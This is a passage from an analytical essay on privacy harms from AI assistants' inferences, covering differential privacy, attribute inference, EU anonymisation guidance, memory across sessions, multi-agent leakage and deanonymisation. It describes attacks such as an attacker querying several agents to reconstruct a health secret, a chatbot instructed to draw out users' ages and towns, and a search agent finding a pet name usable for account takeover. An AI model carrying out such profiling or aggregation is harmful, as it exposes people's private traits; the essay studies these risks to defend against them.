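Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so if we learn that Mr S, a 40-year-old, smokes, we can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established the link before he was born, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. They argue that any definition of privacy that says otherwise would make science a privacy attack.

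The essay was a reply to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues about the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had adopted differential privacy for that census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and Kenny and colleagues took this as evidence that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The predictions rely on how common each surname is in each racial group and on who lives in each area, and the census exists to provide that kind of information. If a voter moves across the country, her predicted race may change even though her actual race stays the same.

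The disagreement is partly about what a privacy guarantee should limit. In *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Datta and Sen distinguish two readings of the guarantee. On the causal reading, it limits how much changing one person's data changes the output, while on the associational reading, it limits how much an observer learns about that person from the output. They point out that the associational reading would forbid publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer. That reading is close to Dalenius's ideal and fails for much the same reason.

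### The text in front of the model

The conclusion about Mr S depends on knowing that smoking is linked to cancer and that he smokes. Bun and colleagues defend only the way researchers learned the first of these, through the study. If Mr S smokes in the street, few people would object to a passer-by noticing. But an insurer who found out by reading his private letters would violate his privacy, even though the study did not.

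Language models use the same two kinds of information. A model learns from its training data that people in Melbourne talk about hook turns, or that nausea is common in early pregnancy. Developers can train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record affects the trained model. But when Ana's assistant reads her mail, the mail is part of the prompt and may never have been in the training data. Differential privacy in training doesn't limit what the model can infer from mail in the prompt.

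If the same guarantee applied to the prompt, the assistant's output could hardly depend on whether the prompt included Ana's mail. The assistant would write almost the same message to her manager whatever her calendar contained, so it couldn't do its job.

Some invented numbers can separate what the model knows about people in general from what Ana's messages add. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women who use the assistant are pregnant. Suppose also that 72% of the pregnant women and 2% of the others leave clues like Ana's (a question about nausea, a clinic visit and juice in place of wine). The clues are then 36 times as likely if a woman is pregnant as if she isn't.

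| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves clues like Ana's | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Does not | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 90 women who leave such clues, 72 are pregnant, which is 80%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds after the clues = odds before × likelihood ratio = (10/90) × 36 = 4 to 1

Before reading Ana's messages, the model can only give her the same 10% chance as any of the 1,000 women. That base rate and the factor of 36 both come from the population, since the factor describes how women in general behave. The messages show which row of the table Ana is in, but without the general knowledge they would be unconnected remarks about ginger tea and a meeting.

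The inference therefore depends on both general knowledge and Ana's data. The general knowledge is the same for all 1,000 women, so the difference between the model's estimate of 80% for Ana and 3% for a woman who leaves no such clues comes from what each of them wrote and did. The argument about the smoker excuses whoever built up the general knowledge, but not necessarily whoever applies it to someone's private messages.

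The chance that a user is pregnant also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of the users were pregnant, the same clues would raise the chance to 27%. A model that weighed the clues correctly but used a base rate that was too high would be overconfident.

### Are attribute inference attacks just imputation?

An inference attack can score high mostly because of the base rate, so a tester has to compare it with the best guess someone could make without the attack.

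Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison for attacks on training records, with imputation as the baseline. If v stands for the known fields of a record and t for a possible value of the missing one, imputation gives:

best guess = the t that maximises Pr[t | v]

In a set of US census records, imputation identified race correctly 82% of the time. The best attack that could only query the trained model was right 83% of the time, and it included imputation. Two attacks that used the model's confidence but ignored how common each race was were right only 6% of the time, far less often than if they had always guessed the most common race.

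An attacker looking for members of a minority needs only a short list of very probable members, so Jayaraman and Evans also looked at the 100 candidates each method rated most likely. When the attacker had 5,000 representative outside records, imputation did about as well as the attack that examined the model's neurons, but it could do much worse when the records were few and unrepresentative. With 500 records from a skewed sample of census data, imputation was right about 46% of the time when identifying Asian people, while the attack on neurons was right about 85% of the time.

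In one test, such an attack worked as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed hospital patients, about 39 in a typical run, and retrained the model, about 23 of them were as exposed as before. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 made little difference either. With 50 outside records, the attack on neurons was still right about 46% of the time when it picked out Hispanic patients, compared with about half the time without that protection. This doesn't contradict Dwork's guarantee, because the model was revealing a pattern in the population and not anyone's record.

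When the pattern is already public, Jayaraman and Evans accept the defence that such inference is just science, because releasing the model gives the attacker nothing new. Otherwise, they regard the release as a privacy risk. They also observe that someone harmed by a sensitive inference has no reason to care whether it came from their own record or from a pattern in other people's records.

Their baseline needs some changes before it can measure inference from text. The tester should record the model's guess with no text, its guess from facts the attacker would already have, such as the writer's country, and its guess from the text. In the invented example, Ana's messages raise the estimate from 10% to 80%, and a test of the assistant should report the 70-point rise. For rare traits, the tester should also count how many of the people a model flags have the trait. In the example, the assistant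 would be wrong about 18 of the 90 women it flagged.

### Two versions of a European test

The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, faced the same problem when it had to decide when data about people counts as anonymous. Its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) names three risks that anonymisation should remove. Singling out means isolating the records that identify an individual. Linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group. Inference means deducing the value of one attribute, with significant probability, from the values of others.

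Listing inference separately matters because a dataset can resist the other two risks and still reveal private facts about people. If every man of a certain age in a hospital table has had a heart attack, anyone who knows that a man of that age is in the table can learn his diagnosis without finding his row.

The opinion also gives an example of how hard it is to keep population knowledge out of the definition. Someone tries to anonymise a small table of workers by shuffling their incomes. The chief executive now appears to earn 5,000 and an unemployed man 43,000. A reader can easily undo some of the shuffling, because chief executives usually earn the most and unemployed people the least. The Working Party treats this as a failure of anonymisation, although the reader relies on common knowledge about the economy.

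Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue in *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques* that the three criteria are neither necessary nor effective. They are not necessary because a record that someone singles out may contain only noise. RAPPOR, for example, randomises each person's answers so heavily that people can plausibly deny them. Its data fails the tests for singling out and linkability, but the system still protects people well.

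Acs and colleagues' objection to the inference criterion is more serious. People publish datasets so that others can infer things from them, so a dataset that permitted no inference would be useless. Dwork and Naor reached the same conclusion, but here it is an objection to a regulator's criterion. The criterion therefore has to be limited to inferences that are specific and accurate enough, and Acs and colleagues doubt that this line can be drawn objectively. A statistic about a whole city seems harmless, but whether one about the residents of a single building is harmless depends on how many people live there.

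They propose to separate acceptable from unacceptable inferences partly by what an inference rests on. An inference that rests on a large group is usually acceptable, while one that rests on an individual's own record is not. To tell them apart, they suggest a procedure called differential testing:

1. Anonymise the dataset and train a model to predict a sensitive attribute of one person in it.
2. Remove that person's record from the original data, anonymise what remains, and predict the attribute again in the same way.
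3. Compare the probabilities from the two runs. If they are close, the prediction came from other people's data.

The procedure applies the idea behind differential privacy to one dataset and one prediction method at a time, so its guarantee is weaker than that of differential privacy. Acs and colleagues also leave open which prediction method to use and how close is close enough. They acknowledge that inferences about a group can still do harm, and recommend that an ethics committee review them. Their second criterion for acceptability is whether someone could use the inference to discriminate or do serious damage. They describe this criterion as partly subjective and do not try to automate it.

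The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has since moved in this direction. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation, keep inference as a criterion but count only inferences that are "specific and meaningful". A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under examination, and go beyond what general knowledge or population data could supply. One way to check whether an inference relies on the data is to remove the person's record and see if the inference still works, much as in differential testing.

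The EDPB illustrates the distinction with the statement "Green is a popular colour". A reader might infer that Connor likes green. That inference would be personal data about Connor, but it does not make the statement itself personal data. In another example, a bank finds from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and then rates a new applicant as a high risk. Because the applicant was never in the records, this inference does not make the records any less anonymous.

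The guidelines also cover AI models. If someone can prompt a model with what they know about a person and get back something new, specific and meaningful, the model fails the inference criterion. Suppose an analyst tested Ana's assistant this way. Removing her data from the model's training set, if it was ever there, would probably leave the estimate at 80%, so the model would pass. Removing her messages from the prompt would bring the estimate back to 10%, so the inference relies on them. Ana's mailbox is plainly personal data even without this test, but the comparison shows that protection ought to apply to the messages in the prompt, because checking only the model would miss the problem.

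In the loan example, the bank may refuse the applicant a loan because of what other people did, even if its records are perfectly anonymous. Whether that wrongs the applicant depends on how the bank uses the inference, which a test for anonymity is not designed to assess.

### What could make an inference wrong

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, which holds that drawing an inference never violates anyone's privacy if the information behind it was obtained legitimately. In one of his cases, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith does not realise that this reveals kidney failure, and he would rather Tom did not know. Tom works it out, and it is hard to say what he has done wrong. In another case, a data scientist learns from public data that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and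 infers that a neighbour who keeps talking about his truck probably does too.

Mainz gives two main reasons. If every step towards a belief is legitimate, it is hard to see how the belief could be illegitimate. And if inference alone could violate rights, people could violate one another's rights just by thinking.

The argument about thinking is persuasive for Tom but less so for software, because an assistant may write its conclusion into a memory file or a message, where other people can read it. Mainz also supports the principle with the idea that someone who gives up privacy over certain information gives it up over whatever that information entails. This works for dialysis, which more or less entails kidney failure, but Ana's clues don't entail pregnancy, since one in five women who leave them isn't pregnant. Mainz holds that the principle covers uncertain inferences too, but the appeal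 to entailment doesn't support that.

The principle is also less permissive than it seems. Mainz allows that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked about Smith's treatment in order to deduce what Smith was hiding. By that standard, the chatbot that Staab and colleagues instructed to draw out users' ages and home towns in friendly conversation would probably be obtaining information by deception. Mainz takes no position on what counts as obtaining information legitimately. Ana gave the assistant her calendar so that it could move meetings. Someone who thinks she permitted only that use can accept the principle and still object when the company uses the calendar to look for pregnancies.

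Whether a person would have expected an inference only partly explains whether it violates their privacy. The Working Party advises organisations to take account of people's legitimate expectations, including their relationship with whoever holds the data. That relationship explains why Ana might accept a guess from her sister that she would resent from her employer. But Smith did not expect Tom's conclusion either, and Tom seems blameless. Expectations also adjust to whatever companies do, so people could come to expect assistants to infer pregnancies without the practice becoming any more acceptable.

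Whether an inference violates privacy seems to depend partly on how sensitive the fact is. Many people who wouldn't mind a correct guess that they like green would mind one about their health. But sensitivity can't be the only test. Mr S's cancer risk is highly sensitive, yet a doctor who learns that he smokes ought to infer it. Even a harmless fact can become sensitive in the wrong setting. Ana's request for juice is no secret from the restaurant, but at a work dinner her manager might infer from it something she isn't ready to announce.

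**Use in a decision.** Khaled El Emam and Cecilia Álvarez, whose view Acs and colleagues discuss, think the problem lies in how people use an inference, because that use may be discriminatory or stigmatising. This view fits the loan applicant's case well, and would fit Ana's if her manager passed her over for promotion. It also leaves people free to think what they like, as Mainz wants. Its weakness is that some people would feel wronged even if no one made a decision about them. If Ana's manager learned of the pregnancy from a hint in the assistant's message and treated her as before, she would still have lost the chance to decide when to tell him. Discrimination is also hard to prove afterwards, so there is a practical reason to control some inferences before anyone acts on them.

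**Unreasonable grounds.** In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that people have some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations evaluate it. They propose a right that would require organisations to justify certain inferences in advance by explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare this right to the right to be forgotten and call it a "right on how to be seen".

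If the proposal applied to Ana's assistant, the company would need to explain why it is acceptable to search messages about nausea for signs of pregnancy, and why anyone needs to know about a pregnancy to postpone a trip. The company would probably struggle to justify the second point even if the inference were very accurate. A maternity clinic that used similar information to arrange care might have a good justification. Unlike a test based only on sensitivity, the proposal can therefore distinguish between two uses of the same inference.

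In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt would limit the right to "high-risk" inferences, so its scope depends on what counts as high-risk. Under the article's definition, an inference qualifies if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify and an organisation uses it for an important decision. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the article requires both conditions, so an invasive inference must also be hard to verify. A guess that someone is pregnant is invasive, but a test can settle it in minutes, so it would count under the article's definition and arguably not under the summary's.

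The right also doesn't replace the other tests. A regulator deciding whether a source is an "acceptable" basis for inferring someone's health would presumably have to consider what people expect and how sensitive the subject is. The proposal adds a requirement that the organisation give its reasons before it draws the inference. For software that may draw thousands of inferences a day, that seems more useful than checking afterwards whether each one was wrong. But it suits planned profiling better than an assistant that happens to infer something while ordering dinner, because the organisation may not have decided in advance to look for it.

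### Whether a false inference can violate privacy

If the model wrongly infers that a woman is pregnant, it has not discovered anything about her. Mainz finds it strange to suppose that a false belief could violate someone's right to privacy, and he limits his argument to correct inferences. He notes that followers of the American legal scholar William Prosser might disagree. Prosser's 1960 account of privacy law counted publicity that places a person in a false light as an invasion of privacy.

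Research on attacks tends to be consistent with Mainz, since it usually counts a wrong guess as a failure. The EDPB takes a similar approach to identification. In one of its examples, someone tries to infer every employee's salary in a large organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. The EDPB concludes that the method does not work well enough to count against the data's anonymity. But the Article 29 Working Party pointed out in 2014 that linking a record to the wrong person can put that person at greater risk than a correct link would.

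Both views are reasonable because they concern different harms. A false inference cannot reveal a secret, so calling it a disclosure would be misleading. But it can still cause someone to lose a job or a loan, and the person has been profiled from private material whether or not the result is right.

The table of 1,000 women shows why a rule for software can't depend on whether each inference is true. The assistant would treat all 90 women who leave clues like Ana's the same way, because it can't distinguish the 72 it is right about from the 18 it is wrong about. If the procedure is objectionable, it must be objectionable before anyone knows the result. A rule that protected only the 72 would also leave the other 18 with an awkward choice. A woman whose nausea came from medication could let her manager go on believing she was pregnant, or correct him by mentioning the medication.

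## Linkability: combining what a person said in different places and sessions

Ana's question about nausea and her clinic appointment each reveal little about her, but pregnancy becomes a likely guess when someone combines them. LINDDUN covers this under linking, which developed from the narrower idea of linkability.

### What unlinkability means

LINDDUN took its original definition of linkability from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010). Items are unlinkable if an attacker can't sufficiently tell whether they are related, and the term has meaning only after the analyst has described the system and the attacker. Pfitzmann and Hansen keep the word "attacker" for historical reasons and accept that an attacker's behavior may be ethical and legal, so the company that runs Ana's assistant can count as one.

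Suppose ten people use a network and an attacker sees two messages. Without further information, the chance that the same person sent both is about 10%. The messages are unlinkable if the attacker's estimate stays close enough to 10%. But if both messages went out at three in the morning and only one of the ten works nights, the estimate might rise to 60%.

Pfitzmann and Hansen also define an "unlinkability delta", which compares the attacker's knowledge before and after observing the system:

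unlinkability delta = unlinkability after observing − unlinkability before observing

In the example, the delta is negative because the attacker has become better at relating the messages. It can never be positive, assuming attackers don't forget anything. The delta separates what the system revealed from what the attacker already knew.

The delta can be zero even when no one is protected. If the attacker already knew how all the items were related, there was no unlinkability to preserve, and observing the system adds nothing to what the attacker knows.

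The definition is about whether items are related, so it doesn't cover what someone concludes from them. A shop that discovers one customer bought a cot and a pram has linked two purchases. To conclude that the customer is expecting a baby, the shop also has to interpret them.

For most of their document, Pfitzmann and Hansen also assume that the attacker can't learn anything about a message's sender or recipient from its content. This assumption suits an attacker who watches network traffic, but not a language model, which mostly works from the content.

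### Ana's account

Ana signs in to her assistant, so her account already links all her requests. She agreed to this, and the assistant needs the link to move the right person's meetings. The table applies the definition to her in two ways, using the invented figures from the 1,000 women.

| Are these two items related? | Before reading her messages | After reading them |
|---|---|---|
| The nausea question and the clinic visit (same person) | About 100% | About 100% |
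| Ana and the attribute "is pregnant" | 10% | 80% |

The delta in the first row is zero because Ana's requests became linkable when she opened the account. An analyst who checks only whether they are linkable will find no change since then. The harm in her case comes from interpreting records that the company could always connect.

The second row relies on the stretched reading of the definition, which counts an attribute as an item of interest. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that the information available to an attacker may depend on how much processing the attacker can do. If the company switched to a stronger model, the 80% could rise even if Ana typed nothing more. An analyst would also need a similar row for every other sensitive attribute.

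Pfitzmann and Hansen regard collecting less data as the only general way to achieve unlinkability, other than giving false information, because all correct personal data makes some linking possible. Ana could at least use separate accounts for health questions and work, but then the assistant couldn't plan her meetings around a clinic appointment.

### The case for the existing category

People who would keep LINDDUN's categories can reply that linking has for some time covered more than matching records. *A Taste of Privacy Threat Modeling* (Wuyts, 2023), a set of talk slides, lists identifiers, combination, and "profiling/derivation/inference" as three ways of linking. It compares linking to playing the board game Guess Who?, in which players collect facts about a hidden character, and identifying to winning it. On this account, the guess about Ana is an ordinary case of linking.

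MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a general guide for developers, similarly tells them to ask whether anyone could link a user's behavior across services or sessions, and whether combining datasets could produce detailed profiles. Its example is a news site that uses one analytics identifier for its articles, forum and newsletter. The operator can see what each reader reads, posts and opens, even though nobody logs in.

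LINDDUN's linking tree also has a node for profiling an individual. NIST applied this node to the first two segments of the genome sequencing pipeline and matched it to the attack in which an insider infers a donor's health from the studies that use the donor's sample. The insider never sees a diagnosis, so the health information is inferred, and NIST classified the threat under linking.

The same analysis also shows that a single node can hide several distinct actions. PANOPTIC divides the attack into actions including assembling data points about a person, "affording revelations" (making available information that leads to further discoveries), and forming a damaging suspicion about the person. These happen at different points and need different defenses. For example, a rule about who may see the study list could prevent the assembly but would do nothing about a suspicion that someone had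 already formed.

Liao and colleagues provide more support for the existing category. They added nine new threat characteristics for generative AI but put none in the linking tree, because they concluded that linking and three other types already captured many of the risks well. In their study of an assistant with personalized memories, only 9 of the 98 threats depended on a new characteristic. Their earlier chatbot study included the linking threat that an outside AI provider could profile employees across the questions a company forwards to it. The three people who analyzed the assistant were experienced privacy threat modelers, so the results are good evidence that experts can file such threats under linking, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary product team would find them.

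*SoK: Managing risks of linkage attacks on data privacy* (Powar and Beresford, 2023) classifies 94 attacks on datasets and argues that all of them, including attribute inference, work by linking data with other information. For example, an attacker can combine a person's location visits with aggregate location data to infer the person's ethnicity. By this reasoning, GPT-4 was also linking data when it connected a comment about a hook turn to what it had learned about Melbourne.

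This describes inference coherently, but it makes the category very wide. If "other information" includes everything a model has learned about the world, almost any use of personal data could count as potential linking, and the category no longer helps an analyst decide where to look. Powar and Beresford partly accept this. They think nobody can list every meaningful connection between a rich dataset and the outside world, and conclude that organizations should manage the risk of linking rather than try to guarantee that it can't happen.

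The defenders seem to be right that LINDDUN has a node that covers the guess about Ana. But finding that node depends on the analyst noticing where the system combines her separate remarks, which in current assistants is usually in the memory.

### How memory brings sessions together

A language model does not normally remember earlier conversations by itself. Software around the model stores text about the user and adds it to later prompts. The details differ between products, but the process usually has four steps:

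1. **Saving.** The software extracts facts from a conversation. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should ignore old memories, reports that ChatGPT may do this at every turn and Anthropic's Claude at the end of a session. OpenAI's help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* distinguishes details that users explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember from information it draws from past chats.
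2. **Summarizing.** The software condenses and updates what it has. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a process it calls "dreaming", which goes through a user's chat history in the background and curates memories from it.
3. **Retrieving.** When the user asks something new, the software selects memories to send with the question. In the simplest design, which *PersistBench* says many products use, it sends all of them.
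4. **Answering.** The model reads the memories and the new question as one piece of text and writes a reply.

*PersistBench* writes the simplest design as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the full set of memories, q is the new question, and ‖ means joining one text to the other. If Ana's memories include the nausea question and the clinic visit, a request to order dinner puts both in front of the model, although neither has anything to do with the restaurant.

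Facts from separate sessions can therefore be combined at two stages. When summarizing, the software might write a note such as "may be pregnant", which an analyst could find by inspecting the store. When answering, the model can combine the same facts without leaving a note, just as it can with mail and calendar entries.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Few people would object to a system connecting the two, but the mechanism is the same as in Ana's case.

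Memories may also outlast the conversations they came from. According to OpenAI's memory FAQ, remembered information can be stored in a memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories from the accounts of real ChatGPT users. It found that 52% of the memories contained psychological information about the user and 28% contained personal data as defined in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The 28% figure probably reflects a narrow reading of the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person and so should cover nearly every memory in a named account. The study also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The other 16% could include the model's inferences as well as mistakes.

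*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that arise across sessions in this way.

### What more context adds to one question

*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) measures the effect of accumulated context by comparing what a model can infer from a single question with what it can infer from the question and the user's history. The test used 200 questions from a public benchmark, where each user's profile consists of questions they had asked before. A model playing the part of a company's server chose between five possible values of a personal attribute, such as occupation, religion or location, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 55% of the time when it saw only the question and a reply written without the profile, and 100% of the time with the full profile.

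The test's design made the 100% figure almost inevitable, so the rise from 55% is not a reliable measure of what history adds. Salemi and Zamani had a model extract each attribute from the user's profile, then gave the same model the profile and asked it for the attribute. The 100% therefore shows mainly that the model could find the same fact twice. It does not show that a history reveals everything about a person, because the test left out any attribute the model had failed to extract.

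The 55% figure is more informative. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, so the clues were in what people asked rather than their wording. But some attributes may have been easy to infer. One of the six types was the user's interests, which a question often reveals.

Salemi and Zamani also tested linkability by giving the model a question and five profiles and having it pick the profile of the person who had asked the question. It was right 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. The four wrong profiles were deliberately similar to the right one, and with random profiles the model was right nearly every time. Even so, the two tests together show that inference can succeed where linking mostly fails. When the profiles were similar, the model could hardly tell who had asked a question, but it could still infer an attribute of that person more than half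 the time. Ana's case is the reverse, because her account already identifies the messages as hers and only the inference remains.

Their own proposal keeps the profile on the user's device. A large model on the server drafts an answer from the question alone, and a small model on the device, which can read the profile, corrects the draft a few words at a time. The answers scored 90% to 96% as high as those from a server model that saw the user's history. The server's accuracy at inferring attributes rose from 55% to 58.5%, a difference of seven questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. This would suit Ana when she wants advice, but a company that already hosts her mail would still have her messages.

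A fairer test of accumulation would add sessions one at a time and check the guesses against independently established facts. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) comes closer to this with a simulation of 300 user profiles, each with 80 sessions of up to ten turns. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage because sessions were shorter and users typed less. By the later sessions, every model tested leaked more with memory than without it, and the gap generally grew over time. The study attributes the higher leakage to what users said rather than how much they said.

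If real people behave like the simulated ones, memory changes what users reveal, in addition to combining facts they would have mentioned anyway. This may be because users ask more personal questions when the assistant already has some background on them. Filtering reduced the leakage but also made the assistant less helpful and less coherent. Simulated users have no real secrets to protect, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

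Replies can add up as well. *DP-MemView* (2026) points out that a protected attribute in an agent's memory can influence many outputs slightly, so that someone who sees all of them learns more than any one reveals. It proposes to apply differential privacy to the whole transcript, attribute by attribute. The simplest way to account for repeated replies is to add up their limits:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

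With an ε of 0.1, a single reply can be at most about 1.1 times as likely if Ana is pregnant as if she is not. Over 20 such replies, the total ε is 2, and the limit for the whole set rises to about seven times. Protecting one attribute interferes less with the assistant's work than protecting her whole mailbox, but someone still has to decide in advance which attributes need protection.

### Several agents with harmless answers

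Facts can also meet without any shared memory, when one agent questions several others. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call the result compositional privacy leakage. In their setup, each agent holds a different table of data, and none of the tables contains the secret, s\*. An attacker tries to work it out:

s\* = g(S)

Here S consists of the attacker's background knowledge and the answers collected so far, and g is whatever reasoning derives the secret s\* from S. Leakage occurs if the attacker recovers s\* even though no agent stated it.

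In one example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. An attacker learns from them that a customer is called John, that he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, and that his claims include no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker concludes that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem.

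The first part of this is linkability in the oldest sense, since the customer number connects the three tables. The last step is interpretation and could be wrong, because John might have bought the monitor for his mother.

Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios, including some where combining the answers was harmless and useful. When the agents only reasoned about each request before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. But they gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask each agent, so this rate is closer to an upper limit than to the success rate of an attacker who had to work out the plan. They also tested two stronger defenses. In one, each agent considered what the questioner might be trying to find out. In the other, the agents shared records of past questions and voted, and any one of them could block an answer.

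| Defense, as tested by Patil and colleagues | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about each request | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Considering the questioner's aims | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing records and voting | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Voting gave the best balance because the agents could together see the sequence of questions, which no single agent could see. But to do this, the agents must pool a record of who asked for what, which creates a privacy risk of its own.

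There is a mathematical reason why checking each agent separately isn't enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents in which each one's output may reveal only a limited amount about its own sensitive data:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

The mutual information between an agent's output and its sensitive data measures how much someone who sees the output learns about the data. The analysis shows that even when this quantity is limited for each agent, the chain as a whole can leak significantly more than the limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

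In an extreme example, a patient is equally likely to have a condition or not, and two agents each hold one piece of information. One has the result of a fair coin toss. The other has a note that reads "same" if the coin landed heads and the patient has the condition, or if it landed tails and the patient doesn't, and "different" otherwise. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the patient, so each agent would pass any test of its own output, but anyone who hears both answers can work out the diagnosis.

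As with Ana's clues, an analyst who checks one flow at a time would miss the combination. When agents choose which other agents to consult, it may be impossible to draw the flows in advance.

### Search agents and public material

Much of what people reveal about themselves is public but scattered across sites that few people would bother to search. A search agent can read those pages quickly and keep going until it finds what someone asked for. In a case documented in *Position*, someone asked ChatGPT's deep research tool about a particular person's pet. The tool, which searches the web over many steps and writes a report, found the name of the person's cat in a comment embedded in an HTML tag, part of the code behind a web page.

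A cat's name is a common answer to security questions for password recovery, so knowing it could help someone take over an account. The name becomes useful to a thief who can connect it to a person and then to the question on a login page.

The tool found the name written in the comment and did not have to infer it. *Position* lists this kind of "direct attribute aggregation" separately from attribute inference, and describes the model as a search engine in the first and an inference engine in the second. Removing the comment from the page would have kept the name from the tool, but removing one clue often leaves a model with enough others to infer a fact. An agent can also do both, for example by finding where someone works, when their running club meets and which school their children attend, and then inferring when their house is empty.

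One documented search can't show how often such searches succeed or how often an agent confuses people who share a name. There is also little research on the subject. *Position* surveyed 1,322 papers and found that fewer than 8% dealt with attribute inference, leakage through agents or aggregation.

Aggregation by search agents fits LINDDUN's definition of linking well, but it is harder to represent in a data flow diagram. The person whose cat the tool found need not have had an account with OpenAI, and the tool may have held nothing about them until someone asked. An analyst could draw the public web as a data store but could not list its contents. It would be more practical to examine the process and test what the agent does when a user names a private individual and asks for the kind of detail that unlocks an account.

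## Identifiability: naming an anonymous person from what they write

Ana's assistant doesn't have to identify her, because she signed in under her own name, but many people write online anonymously. Suppose someone joins a forum about alcoholism under a made-up username and describes a recent relapse. Everyone on the forum can read the post, so the writer's only protection is that nobody there knows who wrote it.

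Pfitzmann and Hansen define a person as anonymous if an attacker can't sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set, which contains everyone who might be that person. Identifiability is the loss of this anonymity. The size of the set depends on what the attacker knows. To a stranger, an anonymous forum writer could be almost any adult who speaks the language, but a colleague who recognizes a story about the office may have only a dozen people to choose from.

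In this terminology, an identity is any combination of attributes that sufficiently distinguishes someone from everyone else, so most people have several. An identity doesn't need to include a name, so "the only left-handed organist in the village" could be one.

### Columns that identify people

In the best-known example of identifying people from ordinary facts, Latanya Sweeney found that postal code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Rough arithmetic shows why the share is so high. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible birth dates, and sex doubles that to about 58,000 combinations. If 10,000 residents of a postal code fell among these at random, each would have about an 84% chance of being the only one with their combination.

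Attributes like these are called quasi-identifiers. They don't name anyone, but an attacker can match them to names in another source, such as a voter list. Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a published table to appear in at least k rows. With k = 5, a hospital might replace birth dates with decades and shorten postal codes until each patient has the same combination as at least four others.

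Someone first has to decide which columns are quasi-identifiers. That is manageable for a patient table with ten columns, but the forum posts have no columns. A complaint about a late train or a joke about a boss could help identify the writer, depending on what else an attacker can find.

In an early example of this problem, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of ratings per person. Any film could serve as a quasi-identifier. Their method compared ratings and dates that were already in a table, but free text doesn't come in that form.

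### Narrowing down a city

Suppose the forum writer mentions over a year that they live in a city of 500,000 people, work as a sound engineer, play in a band and were born in 1986. The table uses invented figures for how common each detail is.

| Clue | Share of residents who fit | Expected number who fit every clue so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | all | 500,000 |
| Works as a sound engineer | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
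| Plays in a band | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Born in 1986 | 1 in 60 | 0.17 |

500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/60 ≈ 0.17

The result is less than one person. Because the writer exists, it is best read as the expected number of other residents who fit. On that reading, there is about an 85% chance that nobody else does.

The same calculation can be done in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one resident of the city takes about 19 bits, and the three other clues supply 21.5. A reader commenting on *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary that Lermen's team wrote for a wider audience, put the maximum anonymity at 31 bits. But 31 bits can distinguish only about two billion people, and distinguishing everyone alive takes about 33.

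Multiplying the shares assumes that the clues are independent, but sound engineers are probably more likely than other people to play in a band. If one in five of them does, 100 people remain after the third clue and 1.7 after the fourth, and the chance that the writer is the only match drops to about 19%. Dependence can also make the writer easier to identify, if few people of that age do the job.

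The calculation also assumes that every clue is true. If the writer gave a false birth year on purpose, the writer would drop out of the set, and the one person left would be someone else. Even when the clues are true, the calculation doesn't produce a name. To find it, the attacker needs a list of the city's sound engineers or enough web pages to assemble one, which used to take a skilled investigator hours.

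### The February 2026 study

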